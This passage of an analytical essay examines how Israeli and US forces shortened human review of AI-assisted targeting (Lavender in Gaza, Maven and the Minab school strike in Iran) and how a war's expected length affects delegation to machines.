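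The army also brought in more people after 7 October, but the Haaretz witnesses said it used them to find more targets. Reservists with no intelligence training joined the targeting directorate and searched for "the small fry", such as people who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. In the equation, *H* went up, but the army used the added hours to raise *N* instead of *t*.

Some of the pressure appears to have come from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts an exchange reported by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, the military's chief of staff, told the cabinet that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi said the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu replied, "I don’t care about targets", and told him to bring down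 buildings.

If the account is accurate, approval was limiting the number of strikes, as the premise about speed and human review predicts. But the pressure to shorten the delay came from a prime minister, not an enemy missile. Ben Daniel's further claim that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI seems too strong, because air forces flattened cities in the 1940s without such software, and Netanyahu's reported answer was to bomb without waiting for targets. Ben Daniel is more persuasive when he says that AI let the army present mass bombing as thousands of separate decisions, each with its own legal justification.

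There is also a serious argument for acting quickly. Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, calls Lavender an "inevitable" part of the conflict. Israel had just suffered a massacre, Hamas was still firing rockets, and any fighter who survived the bombing might later shoot at Israeli soldiers. Militants might also stop sleeping at home once they noticed the pattern of strikes. On this view, Israel could safely delay a strike on any one junior target, but delays across the whole list were dangerous. Israel National News adds that an estimate of civilian deaths does not make a strike unlawful, because under the law those deaths are weighed against the expected military advantage, and urgency and the risk to soldiers can count.

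These are reasons to strike many targets early, but they do not explain checks as short as 20 seconds. The ground invasion began about 20 days after the Hamas attack, and 300 analysts could have spent an hour on every name in 15 days. They could not have dropped all their other work, but five minutes per name would have taken them little more than a day. The enemy probably forced some of the pace in the first days and in cases such as Biari's. For junior militants at home, the evidence suggests that political leaders and commanders chose the pace.

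### When Israel delegated

In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force ran out of known targets after a few weeks. In 2019 Israel announced a targeting directorate to build a bank of targets before the next war. In principle this gave people more time for review, because an analyst can spend days on a weapons store between wars. The army lost that advantage in 2023, when it used up its stored targets and turned increasingly to targets that it found and struck during the fighting.

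Some officers already saw review as an obstacle. In 2021 the man Abraham identifies as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit, published a book under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." He argued for a machine that could generate thousands of targets during a war, and complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. So Israel built the systems between its larger wars, expecting another.

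The army fielded Gospel and authorised its use by May 2021 at the latest, when Kochavi's machine was producing 100 targets a day. The sweeping approval of Lavender's lists and the heavy reliance that the officers described both came in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. Just Security notes that armies would not normally spend effort on targeting junior militants, whose deaths make little military difference, but that AI allowed them to do it with little effort.

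Lavender had existed for about three years before officers began approving its names in seconds. This fits the claim that forces delegate mainly during war, at least when delegating means relying on a system they already have. But neither of the causes from earlier wars applied. The reviewers had not lost contact with their weapons, as drone pilots do, and most of their targets were not approaching at missile speed. The Hamas attack changed what Israeli leaders demanded and would permit, and human review became too slow for the number of strikes they wanted.

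## Review shortened before the first strike: the 2026 war with Iran

After Hamas attacked, Israeli officers began spending only seconds approving each name from Lavender. The United States, by contrast, shortened parts of its review before its 2026 war with Iran began, while its staffs were still preparing target lists. US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, ran the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, which started on 28 February alongside an Israeli one. On the first day, two American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people.

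### What Maven did and what people decided

Maven began as software for searching drone video and by 2026 had become the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it from public demonstrations and Palantir's documents. The system's computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live drone or satellite images. A user can select the target and compare the distance, fuel and time to strike for each aircraft or missile that could attack it. The user can then choose one, order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, can also search documents and look for patterns among thousands of detections.

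People still formally made the decisions. Analysts are supposed to validate the software's labels, and Defense One (2026) notes that Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that AI helped his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. There is no public account of how well it did that work. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, and it could only assume that the software had played a central role in the pace of the strikes.

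The best-known figures on the system's capacity come from the journalist Katrina Manson. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. An anonymous official quoted in her book also attributes a fivefold gain in speed to language models, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

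Analysts can work faster without giving each target less thought. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If he was right, and software now did all the gathering, an analyst could handle 33 times as many targets and think about each for as long as before. A tenfold gain is well within that limit, but a fiftyfold gain (ten times five) would leave each target 2% of the old time, a third less than the analysis alone used to take. These figures are rough, and a language model may also do some of the analysis, but then people have delegated more than the gathering. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, which is easier to believe of a tenfold gain than of a fiftyfold one.

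Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. He could see little information about why the software had flagged them.

### The pace of the strikes

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, and Israel struck over 750 more. Centcom's running totals, reported by The Jerusalem Post (2026), are slightly lower. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the two air forces were hitting more targets a day than in any recent American or Israeli campaign, and about twice as many as Israel hit in the first days in Gaza. By the war's 32nd day, the Trump administration put the American total at 11,000, according to Democracy Now! (2026).

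| Period | Targets struck by US forces | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 900, or over 1,000 | The Jerusalem Post; CSIS |
| Second day | About 300 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Third day | About 500 | The Jerusalem Post |
| After the tenth day | 300 to 500 a day | CSIS |
| Total by the 32nd day | 11,000 | Democracy Now! |

After the first day, the Americans never came close to striking the 5,000 targets a day that Maven could reportedly process. CSIS thinks they were conserving long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. Later, aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The original target list was also running out, and new targets take time to find and validate. So review may have slowed the addition of targets, but for most of the campaign it was probably not the main limit on strikes.

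The first day's targets came from a list that Centcom had kept for years. Many were buildings and bases, which do not move, so staff could have checked them long before anyone ordered an attack.

### How the school stayed on the list

The fullest account of the Minab strike is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Pentagon had not published that inquiry by late October 2026, so outsiders cannot check whether the officials' account is accurate or complete.

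The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and its building had once been inside the base. Amnesty International's study of satellite images found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016 (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. American military records still listed the building as a Guard facility.

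At least one American analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database that targeting staff use. The correction never reached that database, which still had the old entry when planning for the war began.

In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left Centcom less time to finalise its targets. Planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. It then went through the later stages of review, which normally involve lawyers and commanders as well as analysts.

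According to the officials, Maven helped cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes. They were describing the work of compiling the lists, which includes judging how each target serves the operation's aims, and not necessarily the work of checking each building. A staff could compile a list very quickly and still spend an afternoon examining old satellite images. The officials complained that the shorter timetable, together with other weaknesses, left too little chance of catching the error.

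One of those weaknesses was the lack of civilian-harm specialists. The Biden administration had built up teams of them after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Their work included mapping where civilians lived and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack. Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Nobody on that team reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine, if not compulsory. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning.

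The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Earlier reports gave totals of 168 or more.

The mission's account may differ from the officials' on the intelligence behind the strike. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials cited by Bloomberg described only an outdated classification. If both accounts are right, someone had more recent information about the site, which makes it harder to understand why nobody looked at a recent photograph.

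### Old data, haste, staff cuts and trust in software

The outdated record was the most basic cause, because without it planners would have had no reason to attack the building. Such mistakes do not require AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the official American explanation was that planners had identified the wrong building and that their databases still listed the embassy at an old address. But every large intelligence database has some outdated entries, and the Minab entry had been wrong for about nine years without causing any deaths, so the question is why nobody caught the error in February 2026.

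Haste and the staff cuts are best considered together, because the time needed to review targets depends on the number of reviewers. Suppose a first look at one target, comparing its record with a recent image and a public map, takes half an hour. A reviewer would probably have seen painted walls and a football pitch in that time. A list of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Ten people working eight hours a day could finish in just over six days, soon enough for a deadline of about a week, but one person would need about 62 working days.

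A team of ten might still have missed the school, or never have seen the list, since planners had also decided not to involve the specialists. The officials themselves were not sure that a review would have raised questions about the site. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), other current and former officials said that the abandoned programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. That claim is easier to accept than one about a single building because it covers all American operations.

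The evidence on trust in the software is thinner. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, and could not say why. Palantir denied that its software was at fault, and a spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people who knew the contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often develop their own ideas of what such a tool does.

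Even if Palantir's denial is correct, nobody looks for stale records if analysts think the software does and its makers think analysts do. Nobody had decided to delegate this check, but some staff had come to rely on the software for it, even though the software did not perform it. The last stage of delegation therefore happened without the earlier ones.

Defense One concludes more broadly that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the targets. The case partly supports this, but the haste came from the order as well as the software. Planners who had to compile the list by hand might have had even less time for checking, or they might have produced a shorter list. Without the inquiry's report, it is impossible to say which is more likely. The evidence does indicate that an old mistake got past a review that had less time and fewer people, some of whom trusted software to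 flag it.

American officials have stressed that people make the decisions. In October, David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said he believed that a person had made the final decision at Minab. Bloomberg's account does not contradict him, but a commander who approves a target from a wrong record has little chance of noticing the mistake.

The UN mission held the United States, as the attacker, responsible. On 17 September it said it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and had acted recklessly despite knowing of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, but a finding of recklessness does not require intent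 to hit a school. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

### A deadline the attacker set

The timing is unusual among the cases so far.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2017 | Walls and entrances separate the school from the base |
| 2019 | An analyst records the change in an unconnected system |
| 2025 | The Trump administration ends the civilian-harm programme |
| Late February 2026 | The administration demands a massive opening attack |
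| 28 February 2026 | First strikes, including Minab |
| 9 March 2026 | The Pentagon orders long-term funding status for Maven |
| By September 2026 | Centcom adds new software checks and data |

The changes that weakened the review all came before the first strike. Slow target checks had not led Iran to destroy any American units or commanders, so elimination does not explain the changes. Within-war learning does not explain them either, because Centcom had no combat reports from this war yet. American forces had used Maven in smaller operations, but nothing suggests those operations had provided evidence that careful checks of fixed buildings were getting Americans killed.

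The best argument for haste is that the planners correctly expected Iran to hit back. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, according to CSIS. Its launches then fell steeply, partly because of the strikes on its launchers and stocks. Each launcher destroyed on the first day may have saved lives at American bases and in Gulf cities. The planners were acting like a navy that gives its guns an automatic mode because it expects missiles.

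But the United States chose when to attack, whereas a ship's captain cannot choose when a missile arrives. A large opening attack also did not depend on any single building. Centcom could have held back the 50 targets with the oldest records until someone reviewed them, and still struck about 950 on the first day. Postponing the whole operation might have given Iran time to hide its launchers, but staff could have rechecked the buildings in January, or in any of the previous eight years.

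The United States was also far more powerful than Iran. Iranian missiles could kill American troops, but careful review would not have put the United States at risk of defeat. Political choices therefore explain the shorter review better than military necessity does. In 2025 Hegseth had made "lethality" a priority and cut the civilian-harm teams, and in February the administration wanted an overwhelming first day.

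Such pressure is hard to classify as peacetime or wartime. All of it came before the war began, and the staff cuts came months before, but the timetable was compressed only because leaders had decided to attack within days. Planners in that position work to wartime deadlines without any combat results they could use to correct their mistakes.

### What changed after Minab

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Centcom has added more open-source information, such as public evidence of civilian activity, and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar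 with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

Less is known about staffing. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reported in the spring that Centcom had refilled only a handful of civilian-harm posts during the operations in Iran. In October, Centcom held a symposium on preventing civilian harm with technical experts and some foreign allies, but there is no public sign that it has rebuilt the ten-person team.

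Centcom had these remedies in place within seven months, about as long as the British army took to publish its new platoon tactics after the Somme. But an attacker loses no soldiers or equipment by striking a school, so in purely military terms Centcom could have ignored the error. The pressure to learn came instead from journalists, the UN and members of Congress, who made the error politically damaging.

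The Pentagon expanded Maven before it had explained the strike. On 9 March, nine days after Minab, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. By then, a preliminary review had found that American forces were probably responsible. In an opinion piece, Hudson contrasts this with software engineers' practice of stopping new releases once failures pass an agreed limit. He asks why no public rule requires a targeting system to slow down after grave harm to civilians. The Pentagon could have kept using Maven while waiting for the inquiry before expanding it. Pausing its use in the middle of a war might have sent staff back to slower tools and the same bad database.

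The inquiry has moved slowly. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg story, says senior officials intended to hold the report until after the elections, though officials had described it as all but complete for months. A House defence bill would make the Pentagon give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. That clause is weak because the 30 days start only when the report is complete, and the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on.

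### Whether software can restore review

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval, the basic safeguard, may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Centcom has responded to Minab mainly by having more software check the targets.

That could work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 records on a list of 1,000 are badly out of date. Careful reviewers find 15 of them, hurried reviewers find five, and software finds 16. If the software's mistakes are unrelated to the people's, the results are as follows.

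| Who checks | Bad records missed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Hurried reviewers alone | 15 |
| Careful reviewers alone | 5 |
| Software alone | 4 |
| Hurried reviewers and software | 3 |
| Careful reviewers and software | 1 |

In this example, software greatly improves a hurried review. But if careful reviewers see how good it is and stop checking the records themselves, the number of missed records rises from one to four. Those four are also harder to catch, because staff now have a good reason to trust the machine. Before Minab, some staff trusted Maven to perform a check it did not perform.

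The assumption that mistakes are unrelated is also optimistic, because software that checks a target against the same old database will find no conflict. At Minab, the useful evidence was outside that database, in recent images and the 2019 note. The added open-source information may therefore matter more than the AI that reads it, and connecting the analyst's system to the main database would not have required AI. The new version of Maven still cannot correct that database, so unless a person does, the same wrong entry may appear on the next list.

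How Centcom responds to a warning matters as much as the warning itself. If the software flags 100 of 1,000 targets and reviewers spend half an hour on each, they need 50 hours instead of the 500 required to review the whole list. Centcom could spend the 450 hours saved on the hardest cases, or use them to approve more targets, as the Israeli army used its extra reviewers to find more. And if a commander with a deadline is allowed to strike a flagged target before anyone has resolved the flag, flagging the school might not prevent a strike on it.

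The new checks therefore delegate more of the work, since software now flags some of what analysts used to notice themselves. They can still improve the whole review if people keep checking independently, have time to follow up the warnings, and can take a target off the list. Centcom's published changes cover the software and the procedures, but not how much time a reviewer gets or who may stop a strike when the software's output conflicts with the record.

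## How the expected length of a war changes the pressure

Centcom took about seven months to give Maven new checks after the strike on the school at Minab. If a war ends sooner than that, the force fights all of it with the checks it had on the first day. A force's chances to learn therefore depend partly on how long the war lasts. If a war lasts *L* days and a learning cycle takes *C* days, the number of chances to correct a mistake is:

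*n* = *L* / *C*

| Length of the war | Six-week cycle | Nine-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Four years | 35 | 5 |

Both cycle lengths are realistic. Ukrainian units took weeks to respond to a change of radio frequency, and nine months passed between the first day of the Somme and the first large British offensive with the new platoon tactics. In a 12-day war, like the one Israel and Iran fought in June 2025, even the faster force completes less than a third of one cycle.

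These numbers are upper limits, because the months before a force admits that it has a problem must be subtracted from *L*. Murray (2009), in *Military Adaptation in War*, argues that most armed forces impose their prewar ideas on the war they are fighting and adapt only after great losses. In a four-year war, a remedy that takes nine months is in use for about 80% of the war if work starts on the first day, but for only the last three months if work starts after three years.

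One force can also have several learning cycles of different lengths. *The Quick and the Dead*, a March 2026 Hudson Institute report by Clark, Crone and Patt, says American procedures add weeks for classification reviews, months for moving money and years for approving the stages of a weapons programme. It calls for channels that could send tested software to front-line units within hours. A two-day software cycle would give a force six chances to update its software even in a 12-day war, although the force still could not design a new missile in that time.

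*L* may be shorter than the war itself. According to NDU Press (2015), the publisher of the US National Defense University, a democracy fighting abroad has limited time to show progress before voters press it to withdraw. India left Sri Lanka within three years, and Israel withdrew most of its forces from Lebanon in less than two.

A force can also learn before its own war starts. SCSP describes a bloc of American adversaries in which each member's lessons become available to all. But according to JED's *How Adaptation Defines Modern Military Competition* (2026), Bryan Clark, one of the Hudson authors, argues that real adaptation requires contact with a thinking opponent, either in combat or in hostile operations short of war. Copying probably works for a known remedy, such as a fibre-optic cable, but it can't show how a different enemy will respond.

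### What a low or high ratio implies

If the ratio is below one, a force fights with the methods, machines and trained people it has on the first day. A commander who discovers on day three that his reviewers are too slow cannot train more of them or introduce software his staff have never used in time to help. A force that expects a short war therefore has to decide in peacetime which tasks machines will do, as navies did with automatic missile defence. It may instead decide to keep people in a task and train enough of them, and the ratio does not show which choice is better.

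If the ratio is high, a force can start with people in control and wait for evidence, but its shortages grow in the meantime. Suppose an army begins with 1,000 trained operators and, after replacements, loses 2% of those remaining each month. It has about 992 after 12 days but only about 380 after four years. If the amount of work has not changed, each operator then has over two and a half times as much to do. The enemy also has years to find countermeasures, such as the jamming that encouraged onboard guidance in Ukraine.

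Heavy fighting can use up missiles in days, whereas a shortage of trained people usually takes longer to become serious. Regens argues in *Artificial intelligence is transforming the character of war* that AI can help a force get more out of its striking power as its stocks shrink. His examples include the 12-day war between Israel and Iran and the war in Ukraine.

### How long wars last

freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026) analyses the wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War, a widely used academic dataset. The median war lasted 139 days and the mean was 408, because a few wars were very long. The shortest lasted four days and the longest, the main phase of the Vietnam War, 3,734. There was no clear trend over time.

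In a war of median length, a force with a six-week cycle gets about three chances to correct a mistake, while a force with a nine-month cycle is only about halfway through its first cycle when the war ends. About a third of the wars had ended by day 74, and half of the rest had ended by day 261, so only about one in three lasted long enough for a nine-month cycle. Roughly one in ten lasted four years. The second premise, about long wars, therefore applies to a minority of wars between states, though these include some of the most destructive.

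Expectations about how much longer a war will last should also change as it continues. The median war lasts 139 days. Among wars that reach day 74, the median time remaining is 187 days, because the shortest wars have already ended. A nine-month project that looked pointless at the start may therefore be worth beginning in the third month.

This analysis is by a self-described interested amateur, though he published his code. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) found that more than 30% of the 95 wars in the underlying dataset needed a correction to at least one key item, such as who took part or whether the war belonged on the list. The figures also leave out civil wars and all wars after 2003, including the one in Ukraine. They are good enough to show that wars vary enormously in length, but not to predict how long a particular war will last.

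### Four combinations of expected and actual length

Leaders have to decide whether to delegate to machines before they know how long a war will last. A RAND review of great-power wars found that prewar predictions of their length were often wrong.

Israel expected a short war in 1967. It planned to win quickly because it relied on reservists whose absence from work stopped much of the economy. Its air force had prepared a surprise attack for years and destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground on the first day. The war lasted six days, and CSIS's *How to Think About Modern Warfare* lists it among the short, sharp conflicts of the Cold War. An Egyptian officer who understood within an hour what had gone wrong could have done little about it.

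Russia expected a short war in 2022 and evidently hoped to take Kyiv within days. More than four years later, both armies were using drones with onboard guidance that neither had owned in large numbers at the start. A long war that was expected to be short best fits the claim about wartime pressure, because a force enters it without having settled how to fight a long war and then has to decide during the fighting.

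France expected a long war in 1939. It planned to hold the Germans off while a blockade weakened them and French and British factories caught up. Germany attacked in May 1940 and defeated France in about six weeks, which gave the French enough time for one fast learning cycle. Their new commander, Maxime Weygand, arranged a deeper defence around villages and woods, and some divisions fought well in June, but by then France had lost many of its best troops and most of its modern tanks. A force that puts off decisions about delegation because it expects time to learn also risks losing too much before it can apply what it learns.

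Britain expected a long war in 1914 and fought one. Its army was small, and the new mass army could not be ready until well into 1915. Morgan-Owen (2025) points out in *Imagined War* that the Admiralty was ordering ships that would enter service in mid-1915 at the earliest, while the government insured shipping and bought sugar to prevent shortages. These preparations let Britain keep fighting while it learned, but they did not reduce the casualties it suffered in the process.

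The 2026 war with Iran is harder to classify as short or long. Even a war of a few months can be too long for a plan that depended on the first week. The strategist Lawrence Freedman warned in *The Age of Forever Wars* (2025) that defence planners must allow for protracted wars. In a later essay, *Iran and the Forever War Trap*, which Opinion Global republished, he wrote that President Trump's gambit might not become a long war but had "already failed as a short war". American forces had not achieved their main aims, and Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz.

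### What planners expected in 1914

Historians once thought that Britain's war minister, Lord Kitchener, was almost alone in expecting a war lasting years. Bernadotte Schmitt wrote in 1958 that people widely expected a short war and did not take Kitchener too seriously when he predicted that it would last at least three years. Lancelot Farrar later popularised the idea of a general "short-war illusion", which most historians had accepted by the 1980s. On this account, soldiers and politicians risked war because they thought it would soon be over.

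Later research found much more pessimism. Förster (1995), in *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914*, treated the German General Staff's supposed illusion of a short war as a myth. Morgan-Owen thinks it is now hard to argue that military or political leaders on any side agreed that the war would be short. French planners, for instance, meant their first attacks to tie down German troops while Russia advanced, and did not count on those attacks to win the war.

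Germany's war plan, devised by Alfred von Schlieffen, called for destroying the French army about 40 days after mobilisation so that the German army could turn east against Russia. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, his successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, kept the quick offensive even though he was convinced that the war would be long. He tried to build up long-term stocks, but the War Ministry stopped him. Officials there assumed that modern economies were so sensitive that whoever lost the first battles would give up.

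Moltke did prepare for a long war in one respect, but this made the opening even more hurried. Schlieffen had intended to invade the Netherlands, but Moltke left it neutral so that Germany could import goods through it during a blockade. The German army then had to advance through a narrower part of Belgium and seize the fortress of Liège almost immediately, which left less time for diplomacy.

The encyclopaedia article emphasises belief in a short war more than Morgan-Owen does, and reports it among Schlieffen's students as well as in the War Ministry. The German leadership was probably divided. Pessimists could still support the quick offensive because they thought Germany would lose a long war against enemies with more people and resources. Förster also argues that officers wanted to protect their high social position, which rested on their claim to deliver victories.

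A force can therefore prepare for a different war from the one its planners expect. A general who dreads a long war may have the strongest reason to settle everything in advance. In 1913 Moltke cancelled the plan for a main deployment in the east, so Germany could no longer fight Russia without first fighting France. This left its leaders with less choice in July 1914 than they would have had two years earlier. The German advance failed at the Marne after six weeks, ending the prospect of a quick victory, and the armies then had four years to learn other methods.

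### Whether a war between the United States and China would be short

Planners now disagree about a possible war between the United States and China, usually imagined as a war over Taiwan. Gericke (2025), a retired American general, argues in *Win fast or lose big against China* that the United States should prepare to win the first battle. He thinks neither country would be trying to eliminate the other, so both would have reason to keep the war limited. A long war would be more destructive and more likely to escalate. He adds that China might be less afraid to attack if the United States seemed to accept that it would not win early.

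Greitens (2025), in *Pathways to Protraction*, explains how such a war could continue after the first battle. If a Chinese landing on Taiwan failed, Xi Jinping might fight on, perhaps with a blockade, because defeat could threaten his regime. Each side might also demand more as its sacrifices grew, making a settlement harder. Nuclear weapons could also lengthen the war, since a government that felt sure the fighting would stay conventional might take greater risks. RAND's *Thinking Through Protracted War with China* (2025) explores nine scenarios for a war longer than planners usually assume. The Taipei Times (2025) describes one in which China blockades and invades Taiwan, the United States intervenes, and both suffer catastrophic losses without winning.

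China's own expectations are unclear. Greitens finds that Chinese military texts mostly warn against protracted war, though she thinks the fighting in Ukraine may be changing this. Arostegui (2026), in *The 2024 Carlisle Conference on the PLA*, a US Army War College volume, says China is preparing for a long war, and considers one at least as likely as a short one. The two findings are compatible if Chinese planners resemble Moltke, who wanted a quick victory but tried to stock up in case he did not get one.

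Gericke mainly argues about what the United States should prepare to do, while Greitens describes what might happen anyway. Gericke concedes that Japan won at Pearl Harbor and still faced a long war. His preferred model, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, lasted 19 months, enough for two nine-month learning cycles. He would also give army units up to six months to deploy, by which time the median war between states is over. The case for allowing for a long war is stronger than that for assuming a short one, but scenarios cannot establish how likely either is.

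### What each expectation implies for machines

A force that expects to decide a war in the first weeks needs its machines, and the rules for using them, before the war starts. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, wanted to send out drones as soon as a Chinese invasion fleet began to cross the Taiwan Strait, and to harass it for a month while other forces arrived. A month is too short to complete even a six-week cycle. If the drones succeeded, they would also prevent a quick Chinese victory, and a longer war might follow.

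In *Hellscape Taiwan*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) propose a Taiwanese version. From about 80 kilometres off Taiwan's coast, long-range drones would attack any ship they met inside a designated zone, because jamming would make it hard to direct them to particular targets. Landing craft would need about ten minutes to cross the last five kilometres, where drones with terminal guidance would attack them.

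Taiwan would have to write the rule for the outer zone in peacetime, when merchant ships use the same water. The rule is much safer if those ships have left the strait, so someone must also decide how to warn them and when to activate the zone. Taiwan would also need to have the drones before the war starts. It makes about 10,000 a year, or around 830 a month, and even its 2028 target of 180,000 a year would add only 15,000 during a month of fighting.

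A force that expects a long war has less reason to decide in advance whether to delegate every task to machines, and more reason to prepare to revise its choices during the war. Clark and colleagues recommend routes for getting combat data to engineers, simulations for testing changes and secure channels for sending updates back. They argue that without this infrastructure, AI would only speed up thinking, and the same bottlenecks would remain. A force with the infrastructure could widen or narrow a machine's authority depending on its results. But it would have to build most of the infrastructure in peacetime, so even a force that expects a long war would need to make some decisions early.

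Jamming creates pressure to delegate whether a war is expected to be short or long. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises American forces to assume that most future operations will have poor connections or none. He treats buying AI for those conditions and teaching people when to trust it as separate tasks. An operator can lose contact with a drone in the first hour, whereas a shortage of operators may take a year to develop. The expected length of a war therefore matters more when the reason to delegate is a shortage of people than when it is lost communications.

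American planners may find a short war easier to imagine than a long one. Perry World House's *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* warns that the dominance of one planning scenario encourages people to picture a short, decisive conflict at sea and in the air. If so, the armed forces may set careful rules for the first week of a war but give little thought to who will check targets in the second year.

### When length does not increase delegation

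A long war also gives a force time to discover that a machine fails. Suppose an automatic defence examines 50 tracks a day and makes one serious mistake for every 2,000 tracks. It has about a 26% chance of making any such mistake in a 12-day war, but should be expected to make about 37 in four years. A short war may therefore leave commanders trusting a machine too much. Patriot, for example, kept its good reputation from the 1991 war until 2003. A long war can lead commanders to restrict the machine.

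Changing a permission takes much less time than building a system. After the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, commanders restricted the batteries within two weeks. An order can just as quickly give an existing machine more authority, as Israeli officers reported with Lavender. So in a short war, a force keeps nearly the same equipment and training it had on the first day, but it can still change what its machines are allowed to do. A force that expects a short war can build and rehearse an automatic mode and keep it switched off until fighting starts, as long as the enemy leaves commanders time to order its use.

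The strength of the enemy also matters. A force that can defeat a weak opponent in 12 days with a person checking every target loses little militarily by keeping that person, however low the ratio is. American forces hurried their target reviews before the opening day against Iran largely because political leaders wanted an overwhelming start. Leaders may also press for faster strikes when slower ones would win, because they want a quick end for reasons at home, such as elections or the price of oil.
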